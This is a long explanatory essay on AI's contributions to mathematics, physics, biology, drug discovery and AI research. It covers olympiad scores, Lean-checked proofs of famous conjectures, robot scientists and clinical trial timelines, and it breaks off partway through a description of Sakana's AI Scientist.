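The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems over two days, with four and a half hours for each set of three. In 2024, experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of them, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. That score would earn a student a silver medal, but AlphaProof exceeded the students' time limit, taking up to three days on a single problem. Nature published the details in November 2025, according to the Lean project's timeline.

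In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a language model had solved five of that year's six olympiad problems, enough for gold. The models read the questions and wrote their proofs in English, within the students' time limit. They didn't use Lean, as Google DeepMind's earlier system had, so people had to mark the proofs.

Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad* reports objections to AI models' olympiad results. Such models often write many solutions and submit the one they rate best, which is like letting several students work separately and hand in a single paper. The olympiad's president said that his organisation could not validate the companies' methods or how much computing they used. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recalled that he arrived at university with an olympiad gold medal but was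 no help to researchers.

### From test questions to open problems

FrontierMath, a test from the research institute Epoch AI, comes closer to research. Problems in its hardest level, Tier 4, could take a specialist weeks, but each has an answer that a computer can check. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch AI later found errors across the test, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) reduced the level to 43 corrected problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on these in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The corrections can explain only a small part of the difference between the two scores.

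A score on FrontierMath doesn't show that a model can settle an open question. The problems of Paul Erdős gave mathematicians a convenient supply of open questions. He posed more than a thousand problems and offered cash for solutions to some. They range from famous conjectures to questions that hardly anyone had tried.

AI's first contributions were small. 聯合新聞網's *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案* (2025), a Taiwanese report, describes how several people and programs disproved part of problem 367 in late 2025. Wouter van Doorn had an argument that depended on an unproved identity. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, gave the identity to Gemini, which proved it in ten minutes. Tao then rewrote the proof to make it more readable, and Boris Alexeev used Harmonic's program Aristotle to formalize the result in Lean in two or three hours. A few days later, Harmonic announced that Aristotle had proved problem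 124 by itself. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, pointed out that the solution was short and fairly easy and might have been in the training data. The version Aristotle solved was also weaker than the original problem.

An OpenAI model disproved a much better-known Erdős conjecture on 20 May 2026. The problem is how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points lie on a flat surface. A million points in a plain square grid have just under two million such pairs. More elaborate grids do better, but Erdős conjectured that the number could never grow as fast as n raised to a fixed power above 1. *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, a forum thread started by tedsanders, quotes the company's announcement, which describes arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for a fixed δ above 0 and infinitely many values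 of n.

When an AI counterexample appeared that month, Buzzard first asked whether anyone had put it into Lean. Nobody had, according to an extract from his blog in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (skybrian, 2026). On 1 August OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade, each with a Lean proof, according to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026). One concerned a quantum computing question that Henry Yuen had spent a couple of years on as a student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), Yuen writes that Erdős problems are cool but that he feels the importance of these problems "in my bones".

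OpenAI then released 722 manuscripts on 6 October. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results among them and reports that mathematicians call the release "The Drop". One manuscript proves the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize problems, for a special class of shapes. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. The figure of 722 therefore counts claimed results, and specialists will need a long time to read them all.

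### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing) and f is any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side adds up its causes. The difficulty comes from (u · ∇)u, which multiplies the velocity by its own rate of change from point to point. Terms like this can make a quantity infinite in a finite time. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square is 1/(1 − t) at time t, so it becomes infinite at t = 1. One of the Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether the velocity of a smooth three-dimensional flow can also become infinite, or "blow up", in a finite time, or whether viscosity always prevents it.

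On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 AI agents found the proof using a non-public model, under the direction of the company's mathematicians. OpenAI also checked the result in Lean.

In the proof, an outside force acts on the fluid. The Clay Institute's wording allows this if the force is smooth. But a carefully designed force might be what drives the fluid's speed to infinity, and many people would rather know what a fluid does without one.

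There was also a dispute over credit. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge had posted proofs of blow-up for related equations, also with a smooth force. They had worked with language models on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). OpenAI named none of the four in its post on X, according to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI*. Buckmaster alleged that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Lean can't settle this sort of dispute because it doesn't record who had an idea first.

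On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid that starts out calm can reach infinite speed without an outside force, which would be a stronger result than OpenAI's. But the proof depends on a numerical certificate, a set of computed values, that they had not released when Hindustan Times reported on the paper a few days later. Until they release it, outsiders cannot check the whole argument.

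### What the Riemann Hypothesis says

The paper got little attention because Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on the same day. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Leonhard Euler showed that this sum equals a product with one factor for each prime number. Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and found that how the primes are spread out depends on where the function equals zero. Some of these zeros are at the negative even numbers. The Riemann Hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2.

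The hypothesis limits how much the number of primes up to x can differ from a smooth estimate. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula gives about 78,628, which is about 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error is never more than (√x · ln x)/(8π) for x above 2,657. At one million, that limit is about 550. Computers had already checked trillions of zeros without finding an exception, but a single exception further out would have made the hypothesis false.

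AI went from a side result on the Riemann Hypothesis to a full proof of a weaker version in about three months. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had proved something new about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, but Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the weaker version, called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians already knew that the nontrivial zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis states that these real parts stay at least a fixed distance from both 0 and 1. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see even this weaker result in his lifetime.

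### Who contributed what

Alpöge's four-page note includes a timeline that starts with a method from OpenAI's October release and ends 41 days later, on 16 November. Alpöge says the proof descends from one by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a new way to prove a similar statement about equations in finite number systems.

Stepanov limited the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. If each solution counts as a zero 50 times, there are at most 20 solutions. Mathematicians call the number of repeats the *multiplicity* and detect it by taking derivatives, as in calculus. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so Stepanov's method did not carry over to the primes.

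Alpöge says he saw how to combine two ideas in a much simpler problem and guided the work to the corresponding situation for the primes. The proof replaces multiplicity with a long chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over primes and their powers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, so a sum up to one million would need a thousand. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

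Alpöge also admits gaps in his knowledge, particularly about some of the symmetrical functions involved, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). He based his summary of Claude's part on a machine-written one, and he warns that it "might make zero sense". Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and his note is the main evidence for how he and Claude divided the work. That account is much harder to check than the proof itself.

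### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines in all, and no ordinary paper. A day later, in Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the volunteers who had examined the files set out four things they had established:

1. The statement is right. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained the Riemann Hypothesis, and experts had examined the wording.
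2. The files compile. Dozens of people ran the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. The files prove that statement. The checkers wrote the hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the exported proof. Two of these checkers have their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

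The third check rules out the possibility that the proof is valid but proves an easier theorem with the same name. For the fourth, the volunteers ran the checkers on an exported file that could not execute commands, in case the original code was malicious.

A bug in Lean could still let a false proof through, and Lean has had bugs before, so the volunteers used many checkers. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and two versions are unlikely to share a bug (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran another check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also confirmed the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of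 functions.

Alpöge had predicted that others would soon simplify the argument. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. They also posted a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. The shorter version proves the same statements and passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day.

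Writing a version of the proof that people can read is taking longer. Rubinstein used Claude and two other AI systems to draft a guide in the style of ordinary number theory. By 22 November it was 265 pages long but still relied on 13 numbered assumptions that it did not prove outright. Some early reports mentioned a written draft of 250,000 pages. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge has since apologised for a joke about that figure, and that no journal had published a complete readable account by December.

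### Masullo's manuscript and the Clay prize

A second proof appeared within hours of the first. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on the hypothesis for almost 12 years without AI and had written 940 pages. Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate at Stanford, called the argument credible and said it had no major gaps, but Masullo said it was not fit to submit or circulate, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that several people have since used AI to find possible problems in the proof. If Masullo can fix them, there will be two very different proofs, including one that its author can explain.

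The Clay Institute is still undecided about the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

### Three days later

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979 about two calculations on a square grid of numbers. For a 2-by-2 grid with rows a, b and c, d, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. For larger grids, both have far more terms, over six billion for a 13-by-13 grid. Mathematicians have long had a shortcut for determinants, and Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut exists for permanents. Computer scientists call the conjecture VP ≠ VNP and see it as an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with an easily checked answer is also easy to solve.

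OpenAI and Anthropic both supplied Lean proofs that VP ≠ VNP. Three independent proof checkers had accepted Anthropic's, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). But NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic stated in its notes that no human mathematician had checked the proof. Mathlib already had an agreed formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, but for a newer result someone has to confirm that the theorem in the Lean files matches the one in the paper.

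On 24 November, OpenAI published what it claims is a proof that no method of multiplying matrices can have an exponent below 9/4, the figure it had reached in October. The argument supposes that a faster method exists and uses it to compress programs that look for repeated entries in lists. The compressed programs would be smaller than another theorem allows. According to the Russian report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the Lean version covers only methods that never divide, whereas the paper also covers methods that do. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the best exponent is 2. The two claims can't both be right, and it is too early to count OpenAI's lower bound as settled.

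### Why mathematics moved fastest

The main reason is probably that checking a proof takes little work and gives an exact result. A company can therefore set thousands of agents to work on a problem and discard nearly everything they produce, keeping only what passes the check. An AI system also needs no laboratory to do mathematics, and language models were trained on an enormous amount of it.

A long proof can be split into smaller theorems, and Lean can check each one separately. Without these intermediate checks, long proofs should be as hard to learn as Montezuma's Revenge, because Lean gives no partial credit. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent eleven days translating the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. They proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Buzzard, who has a five-year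 grant to do the same job, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. But the project showed that AI could write and check millions of lines of Lean, which the Riemann proof required three months later.

It is less clear how much AlphaProof influenced the recent proofs. Both used Lean to check proofs, and rewarding checkable answers is now a standard part of training language models. But Claude and OpenAI's models can also use ordinary mathematical writing, and Google DeepMind itself switched to a language model for the 2025 olympiad.

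The first milestone came before AlphaProof, in September 2020, when OpenAI described GPT-f, a language model that suggested proof steps to an older proof checker and found some proofs shorter than the known ones. AI reached expert level in July 2025, if the best school students count as experts. The first confirmed result is either problem 124 in November 2025 or, if that problem was too easy to count, the unit distance result of May 2026. Tao and others were using language models in their research by then, but this doesn't establish how common the practice is among mathematicians.

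### Direction and understanding

Critics point out that people still choose the problems and often the approach. In a report that Off the Kuff quotes, Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The Navier–Stokes work also followed an approach that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had introduced, so it probably doesn't qualify as automated science either. The objection is weaker against the proof of Valiant's conjecture, which Anthropic credits to an internal research version of Claude, though people had identified the conjecture as important almost 50 years earlier.

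Another objection is that checking a proof is not the same as understanding it. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, was more relaxed. He said the computer checks proofs much more strictly than he does, but that he still has to work to understand the argument himself (Associated Press report, carried by Head Topics as *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*).

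Mathematicians have proved many theorems assuming the Riemann Hypothesis, and those theorems now hold whether or not anyone can explain why the hypothesis is true. But mathematicians also wanted a proof because they expected it to contain new ideas. Keating found that OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis mostly combined familiar ideas in ways that nobody had previously managed to make work. The Riemann proof looked completely different to him at first glance, but its value to other mathematicians will depend on whether they can extract ideas to use elsewhere.

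## Laboratory science and physics: results that must be checked against the world

Adam, Ross King's robot scientist, made discoveries about yeast long before language models could contribute to research. Biologists knew that certain chemical reactions in yeast needed an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a reaction, but they didn't know which genes produced some of these enzymes. Adam searched for those genes in a *closed loop*, a research cycle in which the system uses the results of each experiment to choose the next.

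### How Adam and Eve chose experiments

According to King, Adam stored both biological knowledge and its own competing hypotheses as statements in formal logic. One cycle went roughly like this:

1. Adam hypothesised that a certain gene produced a missing enzyme.
2. It worked out a consequence that it could test. If the hypothesis was right, yeast without that gene should respond differently to certain added nutrients.
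3. It chose experiments that would help to separate the competing hypotheses, and its robotic equipment grew the yeast and measured the growth.
4. It revised the probability of each hypothesis and started again.

Suppose a hypothesis starts with a probability of 20%. An experiment would slow the yeast's growth 80% of the time if the hypothesis is true, and 10% of the time if it is false. If growth does slow, the new probability is:

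(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67

An accepted Lean proof would settle the question, but this result leaves a one-in-three chance that the hypothesis is wrong. Uncertainty also builds up over a long argument. A research project with 20 steps, each 95% likely to be right, has only about a 36% chance of being right throughout. Neuroskeptic (2026) argues in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* that scientists can never have the perfect confidence in their data that Lean gives mathematicians in a proof.

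When King's team published its results in 2009, Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. The team then confirmed by hand that three of the genes Adam had picked produced one of the missing enzymes.

King's second robot, Eve, looked for drugs. It tested some of the compounds in a large collection, used the results to predict which others were promising, and tested those next. Standard screening tests every compound. According to *Genesis* (2024), a paper from the same group, Eve's most significant discovery was that triclosan, an antimicrobial ingredient in some toothpastes, blocks an enzyme in malaria parasites. Triclosan also blocks versions of the enzyme that resist existing drugs. The group's economic modelling suggested that Eve's way of choosing compounds was better than standard screening.

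In September 2026, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced that Eve now had language models and automated reasoning. The researchers supplied data on the yeast's genome and metabolism, along with earlier studies. Wik (2026) describes in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* how the system then found questions, recommended experiments, evaluated the results and refined its hypotheses. One finding was that glutamate and a compound called spermine together slowed the yeast's growth more than their separate effects would suggest. Another was that a chemical called aminoadipate partly protected yeast from formic acid.

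The findings are modest, and Wik does not report a success rate. A language model can produce hypotheses much faster than a laboratory can test them, so the number of hypotheses would be a poor measure of what the system had achieved. King says people are still needed to set priorities, interpret the wider significance of results and oversee ethics. Even so, the system did more of the research cycle than AlphaFold, which did not choose experiments.

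### Drug candidates from Co-Scientist and Robin

Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin use language models for medical research. FutureHouse is a non-profit laboratory. Preprints first described both systems in 2025, and Nature published papers on them in May 2026. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back as "still often anecdotal". The evidence for these two systems does consist of a handful of cases.

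A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal in ordinary language. Several Gemini-based agents then divide the work. One proposes hypotheses from the literature, and another reviews them for errors and novelty. A third compares them in pairs through simulated debates, and a fourth combines or improves the better ones. A fifth looks for recurring criticisms and passes them to the next round.

The comparisons give each hypothesis an Elo rating, the scale researchers used to measure AlphaGo. But a language model decides which hypothesis wins, so a high rating could mean only that a hypothesis is persuasive, and someone still has to test it in a laboratory.

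One of Co-Scientist's suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, was KIRA6, an experimental compound that nobody had developed for this disease. It inhibited several types of leukaemia cell in the laboratory. A test on liver scarring was more informative because it compared the system with an expert. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford University, used tiny pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells to test three kinds of drug that Co-Scientist had suggested and two that he had picked himself. Two of Co-Scientist's three reduced the scarring, and neither of Peltz's did. The test was fair, but five kinds of drug are far too few to show that the system chooses better than experts.

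Robin looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It has separate agents for searching papers, assessing candidate drugs and analysing data. Based on the literature, it proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away waste. FutureHouse's staff tested some of its suggested drugs on cultured cells, and a compound called Y-27632 made the cells take in more material. Robin analysed the results and suggested measuring which genes the compound had affected. In a second round it proposed ripasudil, a drug with a similar action that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma, and this worked better than Y-27632.

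Robin therefore completed a loop in which the results of one experiment shaped the next. But people carried out every physical step, and an effect on cultured cells is weak evidence that a drug will preserve anyone's sight. FutureHouse went from the idea for the project to a finished paper in about two and a half months, much less time than testing the drug on patients would take.

### Whether the AI already had the answer

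Co-Scientist's most famous result concerned antimicrobial resistance. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry harmful genes. These pieces build their own protective shell but lack the tail needed to attach to a bacterium. The team wanted to know how the same DNA could get into several species. After years of work, it found that the DNA takes tails from different viruses, each suited to different bacteria. Before publishing this, the team put the question to Co-Scientist, which took two days to produce the same answer and ranked it as its top hypothesis.

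New Scientist then reported that much of the answer was already public. Penadés and colleagues had shown in a 2023 paper that this DNA takes tails from viruses, and they had given Co-Scientist that information. The remaining step was to suggest that the tails could come from viruses that infect different species. Penadés said that the pieces had all been published separately and that the system had put them together.

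That could still save researchers a lot of time. But comparing Co-Scientist's two days with the team's years is misleading, because those years included the experiments that produced the 2023 paper and the ones that showed the new hypothesis was right. A fairer comparison would be how long other specialists took to suggest the same hypothesis when given the same papers.

A similar dispute followed Anthropic's announcement in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If that is right, Claude may have learned the key facts from those conversations rather than from published papers. An independent experiment could confirm that the enzymes work, but it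 couldn't show how much Claude had worked out for itself.

Milestone dates are harder to set for laboratory science than for mathematics. Adam was an early demonstration, but it had no language model. The first demonstration by a system with one came in December 2023, when Coscientist, which is unrelated to Google's Co-Scientist, designed and carried out chemistry experiments. Peltz's liver results, published in 2025, are a reasonable choice for the first result confirmed by outsiders, since he did not build Google's system. None of these cases shows that AI had reached expert level or routine use.

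### Physics problems with checkable answers

Physicists can check some theoretical work almost as firmly as mathematics, because they only need to establish what follows from a theory. In early 2026, four physicists used OpenAI's models on a conjecture about gluons, the particles that carry the force holding atomic nuclei together. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an internal model proved it after running for 12 hours. The Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that the group then spent a week breaking down the solution, checking it by hand and writing it up.

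By November, models could solve almost any well-defined problem of this kind that physicists set them. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bangalore, helped create TheoPhysEval, a test of 50 unpublished research problems that would each take a leading researcher about a day. According to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026), the team first put GPT-6 Astra's score at nearly 90%. The team then asked the model to compare its answers with the official ones, and it found subtle errors in some of the official ones. A review raised its score to 49 out of 50, at an average cost of less than $3 for each correct answer. Andreas Karch, who wrote one of the faulty answers, now has the model check one of his old papers every day.

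Raju does not plan to write a second set of problems, because the contributors already supplied the hardest ones they could. The remaining challenge is research where nobody knows the right answer, or even what form an answer should take.

### The Standard Model on a lattice

The Standard Model describes the known elementary particles and every force except gravity. It agrees extremely well with experiments, but physicists rely on approximations for most calculations and lack a complete mathematical definition of the model. One way to define it is to replace continuous space and time with a lattice, a grid of points separated by a distance *a*, and then study what happens as *a* shrinks.

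This works well for the force between quarks but badly for the weak force, which treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. On a lattice, the simplest equation for a massless particle with momentum p contains the expression:

sin(ap) / a

For small p this is very close to p, as it should be. But it is zero at p = π/a as well as at p = 0, so the lattice contains a second massless particle that does not exist in nature. In four dimensions of space and time there are 16 such points, and 15 of them are unwanted. An extra term, (1 − cos(ap))/a, removes the unwanted particles by making them very heavy, but it also spoils the distinction between left-handed and right-handed particles.

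Physicists found a way round this in the 1990s, but in their method the set of particle states to add up depends on the surrounding force field. So does an angle called a phase, which physicists have to choose consistently for every possible field. Martin Lüscher did this for simple forces like electromagnetism. In *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*, Craig (2026) extends Lüscher's approach to the Standard Model by comparing the original lattice with ones whose spacing is a third as large, then a ninth, and so on.

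Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, was visiting OpenAI when he did this work. He proposed the strategy and revised it over several rounds with GPT-6 Astra and outside experts before the model led the final proof. The model also ran checks in Lean. Craig calls the result a "candidate" definition that is useful in principle rather than practice. He leaves open whether the lattice theory becomes a satisfactory continuous one as the grid gets finer. The preprint dates from October, and OpenAI drew fresh attention to it in a post on 15 November, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

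In his blog post *AI and Chiral Fermions*, Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, judged it a modest advance over Lüscher. He was interested to see Craig take on a problem outside his usual field with the model as a mathematician collaborator. But he thinks researchers had largely abandoned this approach for good reasons, and that the problem needs a deeper idea. Woit had not worked through the details of the proof, so his objection is to the choice of approach, which Lean cannot check.

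OpenAI made a much bigger claim in October, announcing that its models had rigorously constructed several theories of particles and forces, including a "unified completion of the Standard Model", as Woit reports in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. A group of physicists led by David Gross received the details, but the public had to wait about a month for the 1,147 pages. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit objects that the unified theory has nothing to do with the Standard Model because it has no Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass. Checking the proof in Lean would not answer that objection.

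### A proposal for quantum gravity

General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of space and time. To combine it with quantum mechanics, physicists usually start from a fixed spacetime and add small ripples, whose smallest units they call gravitons. They then write each answer as a series in powers of the gravitational constant, G. The terms of this series contain infinities that the methods used for other forces cannot remove.

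Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, proposes a way to avoid the series. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who works at Stanford and OpenAI, posted the preprint on 25 November. A *null cone* is the surface that a flash of light traces through space and time, and two intersecting cones can enclose a region. The construction has three main steps:

1. Use ordinary general relativity to solve the equations that restrict gravity on the two cones. This leaves only the quantities that can vary independently.
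2. Turn those quantities into quantum ones, which gives the possible states of the region.
3. Join neighbouring regions by adding up the states on the boundary they share.

Chandrasekaran argues that these sums are always finite. As a check, he considers a pair of gravitons that appear and disappear on a null cone. His method gives a finite answer, whereas expanding in powers of G first gives an infinite one. A much simpler calculation shows how the order of the steps can matter:

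∫₀^∞ dx / [(1 + x)(1 + gx)] = ln(1/g) / (1 − g)

If g is 0.01, the answer is about 4.65. But expanding in powers of g before integrating gives a first term of 1/(1 + x), whose integral is infinite. Chandrasekaran claims that at least some of the infinities in quantum gravity arise in a similar way.

He also recovers the standard formula relating a black hole's entropy to its area, a correction to it that Ashoke Sen had found by another method, and an approximate version of Einstein's equations. He developed several of the calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens that OpenAI paid for. In October he had described how he divides such work, using a different paper as an example. The scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges the answers, while the agents do calculations, try alternatives and review arguments, according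 to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026).

Other physicists were mostly unimpressed. Jonathan Oppenheim wrote that the paper doesn't come close to formulating a quantum theory of gravity, and said that Claude had found a dozen or so problems in it. Hontas Farmer objected that it contains no testable hypotheses and overlaps with published ideas. Nirmalya Kajuri was more positive about how the work was done, and pointed out that the paper contains as much material as would once have taken years to produce. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* collects these responses. Woit dismissed the paper as worthless slop, largely because he had seen thousands of similar claims fail, which is a reason to expect little of the paper but doesn't show an error in its argument.

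The most specific criticism is about symmetry. In general relativity, the laws of physics can't depend on the choice of coordinates. *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a critic's argument that Chandrasekaran assumes this as an axiom without showing that any consistent theory satisfies all his axioms. If the critic is right, the finite answers may not belong to a theory of gravity. Specialists can work on that question with pencil and paper, and a Lean version of the argument might help.

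They could not use the same tools to find out whether the theory describes nature. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), which came out a few days before the preprint, compares two early tests of general relativity. Einstein's theory explained a shift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. It also predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by twice the Newtonian amount, which astronomers checked during an eclipse in 1919. The second test was more impressive because nobody knew the answer beforehand.

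Chandrasekaran's checks are weaker than either of these. Nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole, so his result agrees with earlier theory rather than with an observation. New predictions would also be hard to test. Quantum effects of gravity should become strong at energies around 10¹⁵ times those in the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator, although weaker effects might be detectable in other ways. AI could therefore produce many more candidate theories without bringing physicists much closer to knowing which is right.

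### How long clinical trials take

In medicine, researchers can usually test an idea, but the test takes years. A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, Phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. Drugs that win approval typically do so about ten years after Phase 1 starts.

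In January 2020, the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner announced that DSP-1181, a compound for obsessive-compulsive disorder, would enter Phase 1 trials. They said the early research had taken less than a year, compared with the usual four and a half. The partner later dropped the compound because it did not meet the goals set for Phase 1.

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib has got further. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI to choose the target protein and design the molecule.

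| Step | Date | Approximate years from start |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a target begins | 2019 | 0 |
| Insilico selects the compound | February 2021 | 1.5 |
| Phase 1 begins | February 2022 | 2.5 |
| Phase 2a begins | 2023 | 4 |
| Insilico announces Phase 2a results | November 2024 | 5 |

The Phase 2a trial had 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 ml in the group taking the highest dose and fell by 20 ml in the placebo group. The result is encouraging, but each group had only 17 or 18 people, and the trial was mainly a test of safety. Larger trials for this disease usually follow patients for about a year, because the lungs decline slowly. Better software can't shorten that year, though it might help researchers choose drugs that are less likely to fail.

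So far the evidence that AI chooses better drugs is mixed. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 21 of the 24 drugs that had completed Phase 1 were successful, well above the usual rate. In Phase 2, 4 of 10 drugs succeeded, which is about normal. The numbers are small, but one plausible explanation is that AI has become good at designing molecules that are safe and behave predictably in the body, but is less good at working out which biological process to change.

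Several of the drugs that Co-Scientist and Robin suggested could save some time because they are already approved for other diseases and doctors know a lot about their safety. They would still need trials to show that they work for their new uses.

The most advanced case by the end of 2025 was zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Nimbus Therapeutics designed with software from the company Schrödinger and later sold to Takeda. Two Phase 3 trials that began in late 2023 had positive results in December 2025. It is debatable whether zasocitinib counts as an AI-designed drug, because the software relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning. Under a stricter definition that excludes zasocitinib, no AI-designed drug had completed Phase 3 by then, almost six years after the announcement about DSP-1181.

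## AI systems doing AI research

A researcher can often test an idea for training a neural network in hours or days, whereas drug trials take years. The experiment runs entirely on computers, so an AI agent can write the code, start the run and read the results without anyone handling equipment. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to automate a whole research project, and they focused on machine learning for this reason.

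RAND's *How AI Can Automate AI Research and Development* (2024) says that AI companies make progress mostly through experiments rather than theory, and that many of the tasks are easy to specify and have results that are easy to measure. The gains could also compound, because a better model could help build the next one, whereas better protein predictions don't improve AlphaFold in this way.

### How the AI Scientist writes a paper

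The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with university researchers, uses existing language models to turn a broad topic into a finished paper. The first version came out in 2024. The system works in four phases:

1. It proposes research ideas within a field that the user names. For each idea it writes a title, a reason to pursue it and a plan for the experiments. It then searches a database of published papers and drops any idea that is too close to existing work.
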